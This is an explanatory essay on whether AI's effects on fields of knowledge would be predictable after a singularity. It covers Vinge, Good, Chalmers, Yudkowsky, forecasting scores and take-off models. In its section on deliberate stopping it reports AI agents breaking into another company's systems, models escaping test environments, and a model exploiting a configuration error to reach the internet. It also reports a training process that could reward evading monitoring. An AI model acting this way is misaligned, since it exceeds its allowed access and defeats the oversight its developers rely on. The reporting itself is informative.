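# Would continued machine learning after a singularity make AI's effects on every field of knowledge predictable?

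## What do "singularity", "continued machine learning" and "predictable" mean?

In artificial intelligence (AI), the singularity is a hypothesised point at which machines surpass human intelligence and technical change goes beyond what people's models can predict. Researchers disagree about whether it will ever come, and some heads of AI companies believe it already has. If it does come and AI systems keep learning afterwards, would their effects on medicine, mathematics, law and every other field of knowledge be predictable?

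"Singularity" and "continued machine learning" suggest opposite answers to the question. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who gave "singularity" its present meaning, chose the word for the point where extrapolation fails. But people who hear that a system keeps learning are likely to picture a rising curve and extrapolate it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, combined the two in an October 2026 lecture in Bangkok, at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. According to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), he told officials that evidence of a singularity was growing. He also shared a forecast by one of Anthropic's internal models that US output could, under certain conditions, reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion now. The forecast assumed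 "the technology continuing to get better". Clark (2026) published the text in *Import AI 477* under the title "Inside the Event Horizon". An event horizon is the edge of a region from which no information escapes, so the title seems inconsistent with the dollar forecast, unless he meant one of them loosely.

### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, *John von Neumann*, a founder of game theory and a pioneer of electronic computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and changing the way people live, so that history seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity", after which life as people knew it could not continue. He doesn't date the conversation, and because he paraphrases it, nobody can be sure how much of the wording was von Neumann's.

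To Ulam and von Neumann, both mathematicians, "essential singularity" had an exact meaning. It is a point where a function has no value and near which, at any distance however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so its nearby values don't settle on one for the point itself. A page later Ulam describes how von Neumann made his own political forecasts. He calls the method a sort of analytic continuation, which in mathematics means extending a function from a region where it is known into one where it is not. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right. After the war he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too rational a view of why historical events happen.

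*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, proposed a mechanism for a singularity. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. This loop, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, is now called recursive self-improvement. It leads to an explosion only if each round of improvement is large enough and quick enough to keep the next one going, a condition that models of take-off speed address.

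Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He expected the first one to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought a theory of how the brain works would partly explain its behaviour. He made no such predictions about later machines because ultraintelligent machines would design them all, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

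Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and published it the next year in the magazine *Omni*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the passage, which likens the transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. The entry also includes a 2001 interview in which Vinge distinguishes his idea from von Neumann's. Von Neumann meant technology so advanced that people could no longer see where it led. Vinge attributed the singularity to the creation of something smarter than human beings. Once the creative impetus no longer came from people, he said, the results would be "in some sense unknowable".

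Vinge (1993) gave the fullest statement of the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He argued by analogy. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals, and they would presumably create even more intelligent machines on a shorter time scale. Vinge called this "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

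Yet Vinge did extrapolate from past trends to date the singularity, though not to predict what would come after it. Computer hardware had improved along a steady curve for decades, and largely on that basis he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He repeated this range, which ends in about four years, in the notes for a talk, Vinge (2010). He also wrote that if engineers could not automate the design work behind faster chips, the hardware curves would level off and no runaway would follow.

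Vinge may not have given up on prediction as completely as his 1993 wording suggests. In slides for another talk (Vinge 2005), he compared the singularity to a point in mathematics where some regularity is lost, though nothing there has to become infinite, and to a place in physics where the rules change. He described what lies beyond as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". This is a claim about degree, so it leaves room for some forecasts to succeed.

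The black-hole comparison also combines two different failures of prediction, which a text from the Long Now Foundation distinguishes. The singularity is the anomaly at the centre, where, in Stephen Hawking's words, "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down". The equations fail there for everybody. The event horizon is the boundary around it, past which light cannot return to an outside observer, though someone on the inside might see perfectly well. A person who calls the future after superintelligence unforeseeable could mean either kind of failure.

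By 2026 people were using the word even more loosely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports the remark and explains the term as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself and progress may become hard to control. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) describes the turning point that Silicon Valley's leaders proclaim as one at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up. Researchers objected to the July claims. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Stuart Russell, of Berkeley, doubted that Altman himself believed the threshold had been met, since Altman expected AI to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March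 2028. In the looser sense, AI's effects are unpredictable mostly because change is fast, and a faster forecaster might overcome that. In Vinge's sense, speed alone would not be enough, and the singularity is still hypothetical.

### Three schools that disagree about forecasting

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these uses into three schools of thought and stated a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

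The school of *accelerating change*, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, observes that technological change accelerates further change. People expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, so they expect too little. In its strong form, the school claims that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, that can be used to predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

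Yudkowsky attributes the *event horizon* school to Vinge. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a future in which something smarter produces it will differ in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that one would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable.

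Good and Yudkowsky belong to the *intelligence explosion* school, which starts from a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology that can in turn improve intelligence. In the strong version of this view, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and capability rises far past the human level before physical limits stop it.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky's example is someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. A strict believer in accelerating change considers this method sound, while a strict believer in the event horizon considers it impossible because the forecaster is trying to outguess a mind better than his own. The intelligence explosion also undermines the forecast,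 because with machines doing the research, progress would run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and the old curve would give dates that are much too late. This last objection applies only to that curve and leaves open whether another would do better.

Public statements often combine the vocabulary of the event horizon school with the accelerating change school's method of forecasting by year. In a June 2025 essay, Altman wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon". According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he also predicted there that AI systems would have novel scientific insights by 2026 and that robots working in the physical world would be common by 2027.

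AI's effects could be predictable to a degree somewhere between "fair precision" and "absolutely unpredictable". The second description is easier to refute, because one kind of reliable forecast would be enough. LessWrong, a discussion site on reasoning and AI, suggests in its entry on the event horizon thesis that someone who knew a superintelligence's goals could expect it to achieve them without knowing how it would do so.

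### What continues when learning continues

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote, whereas in machine learning the programmer writes a procedure that extracts the rules from examples. A program that estimates tomorrow's temperature from today's weather readings, for instance, begins with a formula full of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It makes an estimate, compares it with the actual temperature, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over many thousands of repetitions the error shrinks. Engineers then test the program on days that were not among its examples, because a program that has only memorised its examples will do badly there.

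The large language models behind today's chatbots have billions of parameters and learn in the same way, by guessing the next word or piece of a word in huge quantities of text. Developers usually train them further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as code that runs. Training produces a fixed set of parameters, called the model, which in most products doesn't change as people use it.

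"Continued machine learning" can therefore mean three things.

*Learning in use* means that a system changes lastingly through its work, as an employee does. Current systems mostly do not. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares using them to working with a brilliant, highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

*Training new generations* means that a developer builds a successor and retires the old model. AI currently improves this way, and releases have become more frequent. Shivam cites Forbes data in which Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next frontier model, then 73, with an average of roughly 60 days across 2026. However, a company can release models more often without making larger advances, since version numbers are partly a marketing decision.

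*Improving the learning methods* means changing the procedure itself, so that the same data or computing power yields a better model. Shivam reports an internal Anthropic test on speeding up the code that trains models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model achieved an average speed-up of about 52 times, while a skilled human achieved about four times. The test covers only a narrow task. It does show AI working on the process that produces AI, though faster training code is a smaller advance than a new principle of learning.

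Each kind of continued learning gives forecasters different evidence. New generations of systems have release dates and test scores, to which forecasters can fit a curve. A better learning method may change that curve, and data gathered under the old method cannot show by how much. Learning in use could also make forecasting harder, because copies of one system in a thousand hospitals, each learning from its own patients, might gradually become somewhat different unless their makers merged what they had learned.

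### What would count as predicting

A forecast can be good in one respect and useless in another, and four respects matter here.

Whether AI's effects are predictable depends partly on whether the prediction is about an action, an outcome or a broad trend. An *action* is a particular step, such as the next line an AI system will write in an attempted proof. An *outcome* is a result, such as whether the system proves the theorem by the end of the year. A *broad trend* might be that computers will settle more open problems in each coming decade than in the one before. Someone may be unable to predict the proof's next line but able to predict the trend with confidence, so evidence that actions are unpredictable does not settle whether trends are.

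Whether something is predictable also depends on who or what is predicting it. Vinge described the change as it would look "from the human point of view". A developer with unpublished test results may foresee effects that the public cannot, and an AI system might foresee some that are beyond any developer.

Predictability also depends on how far ahead a forecast reaches, and calendar time is a poor measure of that distance. In 1993, Vinge was willing to give a window for the singularity that ended in 2030, but he wrote that he had only analogies for the month or two after it. The number of rounds of improvement may be a better measure. If a new model appears every 444 days, a one-year forecast covers less than one generation of models, but if one appears every 60 days, the same forecast covers just over six.

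Finally, predictions differ in precision. Vinge's window was 25 years wide. The statistics for 2030 can confirm or refute Clark's figure of $44 trillion, provided that the "certain conditions" attached to it hold. Altman predicted that robots would be "commonplace" by 2027, but without a number for "commonplace", two honest people could disagree at the end of that year about whether he was right.

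Forecasts stated as probabilities need their own tests. *Calibration* is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives many events a probability of 80 per cent, about 80 per cent of them happen. The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Answering 0.5 to every question always gives a score of 0.25, which is a convenient baseline.

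Squaring the error rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. The second term is the uncertainty in the event itself. If the true chance is 0.8, even a perfect forecast has an expected score of 0.16. If the true chance is 0.5, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 expected from a forecast of 0.5.

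The two terms correspond to two things people may want when they ask for predictability. They may want forecasters to know the odds, or they may want the odds to be close to 0 or 1. After a singularity, forecasters might be well calibrated and still be unable to say much more than "about even" on the most important questions. Their calibration would also be hard to check, because that takes many questions with known answers, and a singularity would happen only once, if at all. Forecasters can build a record on smaller questions beforehand, but people who believe in the event horizon dispute that the record would still apply afterward.

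### Fields and professions

A *downstream effect* is a change in research, work or institutions that an AI capability causes. A field of knowledge is a body of questions, methods and accepted results. A profession is a group of people who earn a living by applying such knowledge, usually under rules about who may practise and who answers for mistakes. Shivam recounts that in July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for decades. The counterexample changed the field by settling the question, but it does not follow that universities will hire more or fewer mathematicians.

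In his 1993 essay, Vinge also expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs, until truly productive work belonged to an ever smaller elite. Employment and wage figures can test that forecast, but not whether chemistry or history has advanced in understanding. Testing that would require looking at the results in those fields, how well they replicate and how long they took to reach.

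To predict AI's effects on "every" field of knowledge, a forecaster would have to be right about the slowest field as well as the average. Clark told the officials in Bangkok to expect far faster change across all fields. As a claim about direction, this could well come true even if forecasts of size and timing failed in most individual fields.

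## Would AI systems keep improving after a singularity?

Clark's $44 trillion forecast assumed that AI would keep improving. Whether it could do so after a singularity depends first on what "singularity" means, because under some definitions there is no period after it.

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's analysis of Good's intelligence explosion, describes one such version, the "speed explosion". Suppose that AI programs design faster computers and then run on them, and that each doubling of speed takes two years of design work at the original speed. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which time speed has doubled infinitely many times. The calculation gives no speed for year five. Chalmers points out that finite energy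 alone would keep a real process from completing the series.

Vinge never intended the name "singularity" to suggest infinity, and in a reply to critics in about 1998 he conceded that this suggestion was probably the name's greatest weakness. His kind of singularity would be followed by a period in which AI systems might or might not keep improving.

### Chalmers's argument for continued improvement

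Chalmers defines three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (the amplification premise).

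Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban, that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. The singularity, in Vinge's sense, arrives with AI+, so the amplification premise is the claim that improvement continues afterwards.

The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Copying a human brain neuron by neuron may not be either, since making the copy more accurate would not make it more intelligent. Machine learning looks more promising, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

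Chalmers supports the amplification premise by turning Good's loop into a proof by induction. He assumes that the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some factor *δ*, and that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The first AI+ can then build a successor more intelligent than itself by a factor of *δ*, the successor can do the same, and after *n* rounds intelligence has grown by a factor of *δⁿ*. If *δ* is 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 rounds.

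Chalmers's argument depends mostly on the assumption about design ability, which he calls the proportionality thesis. He notes that this assumption only has to hold for enough rounds to reach AI++, so his argument could succeed and improvement could still stop soon afterwards.

It could also fail before then. Chalmers's example of diminishing returns is a 10 per cent gain that leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Compounded forever, those gains total about 21 per cent. Shrinking gains don't always imply a ceiling, though. If the gains were 10 per cent, then a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on, intelligence would eventually pass any level, but it would take about 620 rounds just to double. A forecaster concerned with the next century could treat growth that slow as a plateau.

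Chalmers replies that small differences in design ability can have large effects. His example is that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. This gives his claim only limited support, because it compares two people's achievements in one subject and does not measure how much more intelligent Turing was. Chalmers has a better argument against a ceiling near the human level, which is that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the limit of what is possible.

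The answer also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one. A prediction of "steady improvement" therefore means very little unless it specifies a test.

Even if one ability really grows, others may not keep up. Chalmers separates the self-amplifying ability, which might be programming, from the abilities people care about, such as solving scientific or social problems. He says programming *strictly tracks* another ability if a system that is twice as good at programming is always at least twice as good at the other. It *loosely tracks* the other ability if enough skill at programming eventually brings any given level of it. Loose tracking is enough for his conclusion, but a forecaster can't use it to predict when the other ability will reach a given level.

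Evidence from AI companies covers only the early rounds of self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. To support proportionality, that speed-up would have to persist or grow over successive generations. Anthropic's June report doesn't settle whether it would. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* points out that the report doesn't separate gains due to self-improvement from gains due to more computing power, more data and human research. Scientific American quotes a passage in which Anthropic called recursive self-improvement "not inevitable" and said that the company had not reached it yet.

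### Limits from data

Noise sets a minimum expected error for predictions made from a fixed set of measurements, which is the *q*(1 − *q*) term in the expected Brier score. If a patient's scan and records leave an 80 per cent chance of a tumour, a superintelligence with no other information can do no better than a student who knows that probability. A new blood test that separated patients with tumours from those without would lower the minimum, and a more capable system might invent such a test.

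Better measurements take time, and so does replacing the human writing that language models learn from. Once a developer has used nearly all of that writing, it can train models on text that other models produce. This works well where a computer can check the answers. A program can learn from millions of games of chess against itself, because the rules determine who won. Another program can attempt proofs and keep the valid ones. Neither method reveals whether a drug is safe, because nothing the system already has contains the answer.

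Drug trials require patients, and halving the random error in an average result takes four times as many, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. A trial that measures five-year survival lasts at least five years, however fast the AI system is. A more intelligent system could help by choosing better experiments, running many at once or finding an early sign that predicts survival. Simulation could replace some trials, but only where scientists already understand the underlying processes well enough to program them.

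Systems that learn in use also face catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data can make them worse at what they learned earlier. Consider a program with a single parameter *w* that predicts *y* = *wx*. Training on one hospital's data moves *w* to 2. Training on a second hospital's data then moves it to 3, which makes the program's predictions for the first hospital wrong. A large network has room for both patterns, but each training step reduces the error only on the current examples, which don't include older ones unless the developer adds them. Developers can mix old examples with new ones, protect the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks, or retrain from the beginning. Retraining avoids the problem but takes a lot of computation, so forgetting may slow learning in use without preventing progress from one generation of systems to the next.

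### Energy, hardware and research effort

Computing also has a minimum energy cost. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At a room temperature of 20 °C, or 293 kelvins, the bound is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 293 × 0.693 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that many developers have used to train models, draws up to 700 watts and performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, which is a rough guess, the minimum is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the chip uses about 250,000 times as much. Engineers could double its efficiency about 18 times before reaching that minimum.

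At one doubling every two years, that would take 36 years. On the speed explosion's timetable, it would take about eight minutes less than four years. So the faster hardware improves after a singularity, the sooner this limit matters.

The bound applies to erasing information, not to intelligence, and in principle a computer could do most of its work reversibly, erasing little. Better algorithms can also get more from the same number of operations, and companies can build more power stations. Chalmers observes that most feedback loops in nature eventually slow or stop because resources such as energy are limited, but he expects foreseeable supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

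Discoveries may become harder to make long before energy runs short. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measured research effort as research spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as much effort by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The paper also found that, across the US economy, the growth produced by a given amount of research effort halves about every 13 years, so effort must double in that time to keep growth constant.

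Chip density still rose at a roughly steady rate for four decades, because companies hired enough researchers to offset the growing difficulty of improving chips. After a singularity, developers could add researchers by copying programs, which takes far less than 13 years. The growth equation in models of take-off addresses whether the copies' work would outpace the growing difficulty. But the extra effort would help less in fields where progress has to wait for trials or expensive instruments.

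### Murphy's Counterpoint

In his replies to critics, Vinge imagined how the whole process might fail. He pretended to be writing in 2050, with no superhuman machine in sight, and to be explaining why this had been obvious all along. His explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the idea that the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's speed, memory and bandwidth.

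Under such a rule, each doubling of hardware adds the same amount to the software's score. If ten doublings bring the score to 10, reaching 20 takes ten more, or about a thousand times the hardware. Reaching 40 takes another twenty, or about a million times more hardware again. Exponential growth in hardware therefore produces linear growth in what people can do with it.

Even steady improvement might not last. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which ambitious software projects fail so badly that customers stop wanting faster chips. Chipmakers then slow their plans, and Moore's law fails although no physical barrier is evident. Materials research also stagnates, partly because it depended on newer computers. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), he had expected some simple, regular structures, such as memory, to keep improving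 after other hardware levelled off.

Vinge did not claim that the Counterpoint was true, and he called his own statement of it a bungle because it gave no measure of effectiveness. He said he would bet on the Counterpoint if people kept building large systems by conventional, deterministic software engineering, and on the singularity if the most powerful hardware came to rely on non-deterministic, biological methods.

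Machine learning resembles the second case, since developers train networks on examples instead of writing every rule. In 2010, Chalmers thought software was the biggest bottleneck and did not expect human-level AI within three decades. Progress since then has made that forecast look too cautious. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data or computing power, still support something like the Counterpoint, because each further cut in error by the same percentage requires multiplying the resources.

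### Deliberate stopping

Developers could also choose to stop. Chalmers thought such "motivational defeaters" were the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Prinz (2013), another philosopher, worried more that human life would end before one could happen. OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in 2026, which gives some indication of how long a voluntary stop lasts.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI did this after its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. It was also preparing a model, Astra, that seemed likely to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of ability at cyberattacks.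 At the time of publication, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some other work had resumed under tighter controls, and OpenAI stated that the pause "did not halt all research".

Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. Its Claude models had reached the internet and hacked other systems during security tests. Nolan (2026) compares the two companies' responses in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that Anthropic suspended some of its riskier exercises for several weeks and built a safeguard to keep training from rewarding models for evading monitoring. By 31 August, most of the exercises had resumed, and some were waiting for human review or further changes.

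OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Before restarting, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and its engineers fixed the flaws the agents found. It restarted on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In a separate review, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

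The Straits Times reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by January.

The pauses with known end dates lasted days or weeks, and Anthropic's latest delay had not ended when Amodei announced it. They are evidence that companies will accept delays, but not that any company will stop for good while its rivals continue. When Chalmers discussed the matter with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the US government would probably not block such AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. All of this happened while people still decided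 what to train. After a singularity, that decision might depend on the AI systems' own goals, and Chalmers allows that the systems could be disinclined to create successors.

Amodei's other measure, a wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, may matter more for forecasting. Anthropic will wait 14 days, though he recommended 60 to 90. If each round of improvement must wait for the one before it, and a round takes 60 days of work, a 14-day wait cuts the number of rounds in a year only from about six to about five. If AI systems shortened the work to one day, the same wait would cut the number from 365 to about 24. A 90-day wait would allow no more than about four rounds a year, however fast the systems became. The speed explosion requires rounds to shrink towards zero, so it could not happen under such a rule. But the rule would have to bind every leading developer, and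 a single round could still bring a surprisingly large advance.

### Plateau, steady improvement or acceleration

None of these limits clearly stops AI systems from improving past the human level, but there is no proof that they must keep improving indefinitely. Forecasters therefore have to consider three possible courses.

On a *plateau*, AI capability stops rising, or rises too slowly to matter. This could make AI much easier to forecast. In noughts and crosses, anyone can work out the best play, so a stronger computer has no advantage. Two perfect players will always draw, although an observer may not know which corner the first will choose. If AI systems reached a similar ceiling at diagnosing disease from a given scan, a hospital could measure their accuracy once and rely on that result for years.

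Yet AI's effects on knowledge could keep changing during a plateau. A system that never improved could still prove new theorems every day, and courts and hospitals might take decades to decide how to use it. A plateau would also be hard to recognise while it was happening, because a two-year gap between advances might mark a permanent limit, a shortage of data or a long pause.

With *steady improvement*, forecasters can extend a curve, but small errors in its growth rate compound. Suppose they know only that capability grows by between 8 and 12 per cent per generation. After six generations, the higher estimate is about 1.2 times the lower one. After 49 generations, it is about six times the lower one, because capability has multiplied by about 258 at the higher rate and 43 at the lower. The systems also become able to do things that nobody thought to forecast, so even a correct curve leaves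 out some of their effects.

*Acceleration* shortens the useful range of a forecast in calendar time. On the speed explosion's timetable, a ten-month forecast made at the start covers no doublings. One made just after the third year covers two, and one made a few months later would run past the end of the series. If forecasters can predict only two doublings ahead, their range shrinks from years to months and then to days.

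Acceleration would not necessarily make the more distant future harder to predict, because systems would sooner reach whatever limits exist, and some of those limits, such as Landauer's bound, are already known. A forecaster might then have a fair idea of how efficient conventional computers would be a century after the singularity, but almost no idea what they would be doing in its second year.

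## How fast would the take-off be, and can its speed be forecast?

How quickly the range of a forecast would shrink depends on the speed of the *take-off*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished slow take-offs, which last decades or centuries, from moderate ones, which last months or years, and fast ones, which last minutes, hours or days. He argued that governments could pass laws and negotiate treaties during a slow take-off but would have to improvise during a moderate one, and that a fast one might be over before most people knew it had begun.

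The current debate is mostly about take-offs that Bostrom would call moderate. Forecasters who expect an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 generally think AI would need months, not hours, to go from taking over AI research to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. Bostrom also measures take-off from the point where AI reaches human level, so unless Altman is right that the singularity has arrived, researchers can so far measure only the progress that precedes take-off. They study this progress because the feedback loop that would drive a take-off, in which AI systems help with AI research, already exists in a weak form.

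### A simple model of the feedback

Two effects oppose each other in that loop. More capable systems add research labour, which speeds up progress, while the remaining ideas get harder to find, which slows it down. Growth economists combine the two in one equation. If *A* is AI capability and *c* is a constant that sets the initial pace, then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*ᵈ.

The exponent *d* is the gain from more AI research labour minus the loss from ideas getting harder to find. Suppose that each time capability *A* doubles, the added labour raises the growth rate by 23 per cent (a factor of 2^0.3) and the difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it by 13 per cent (a factor of 2^−0.2). Then *d* is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the growth rate rises by about 7 per cent (a factor of 2^0.1) with each doubling.

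Because each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2ᵈ, each doubling takes 2⁻ᵈ times as long as the last. If *d* is zero, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If *d* is negative, capability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *d* is positive, the doublings get shorter, and if the first takes *T* months, infinitely many fit into *T*/(1 − 2⁻ᵈ) months. Chalmers's speed explosion is the case where *d* equals 1.

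Anthropic's June report put the doubling time of one common measure, the length of task that AI can complete, at roughly four months. With a first doubling of four months, the equation gives these results:

| *d* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Doublings after 12 months | Doublings after 20 months | Mathematical blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 7% longer | 2.8 | 4.4 | never |
| 0 | the same | 3.0 | 5.0 | never |
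| 0.1 | 7% shorter | 3.2 | 5.9 | about 60 months |
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 3.5 | 7.5 | about 31 months |
| 0.3 | 19% shorter | 4.0 | 13.4 | about 21 months |

After a year, capability has grown about 7-fold in the top row and 16-fold in the bottom one, a difference that an imprecise test might miss. Eight months later, it has grown about 21-fold in the top row and 11,000-fold in the bottom one. So forecasters would need an accurate estimate of *d* early on, when their data are least useful for estimating it.

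They also have to choose a scale for *A*, which is the problem Chalmers raised about measuring intelligence. The choice has a limited effect in this equation. For example, measuring *A*² instead of *A* would halve *d* but leave its sign and the blow-up date unchanged.

No real capability becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before the date in the last column. When *d* is 0.3, a doubling takes only about a week by month 20. Developers now need weeks or months to train a large model, and nobody can double the supply of chips and electricity every week. Work that AI cannot speed up also takes a growing share of the time. If 30 per cent of a project consists of waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast researchers would finish it only about 3.3 times sooner. Extra labour then adds less and less, *d* falls, and growth slows. The blow-up date is best read as the latest date by which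 some limit must take effect, and the equation does not give AI's capability at that point.

### The argument that it would be fast

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to infer the returns to better minds from human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and evolved under ordinary natural selection in a few million years, yet people built cities and went to the Moon. If improvements to minds had met steeply diminishing returns near the human level, the gap between what humans and chimpanzees can do should have been much smaller. Evolution also never redesigned its own method of search, as an AI system might. This argument concerns the sign of *d* and rests on a single case, so it cannot provide the value a forecaster would need to predict a date.

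*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, asks whether better software alone could keep the loop of AI improving AI going while the stock of chips stayed fixed. The answer depends on how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. If that number is more than one, and AI does all the research, each improvement comes sooner than the last. The history of software led Eth and Davidson to think that it might well be more than one. A second Forethought paper that year, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, gave a probability of about 60 per cent that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would fit more than ten.

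A joint paper by 22 researchers in September 2026 was more cautious. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, some of the paper's tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take people months. That would be an important input to the loop, but AI could carry out long projects without being good at choosing which ones to attempt.

### The argument that it would be slow

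The economist Robin Hanson debated the subject with Yudkowsky in 2008. He argued that progress comes from many small innovations scattered across the economy, so a project that improved itself in private would fall behind a world of specialists trading with one another. He thought people differ so much from chimpanzees because people accumulate culture, which is shared across many brains. He objected mainly to the idea that one system would suddenly overtake everyone else, and thought growth as a whole could still be fast. The world economy took roughly a thousand years to double in the farming era and now takes about 15, and Hanson calculated that another transition of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

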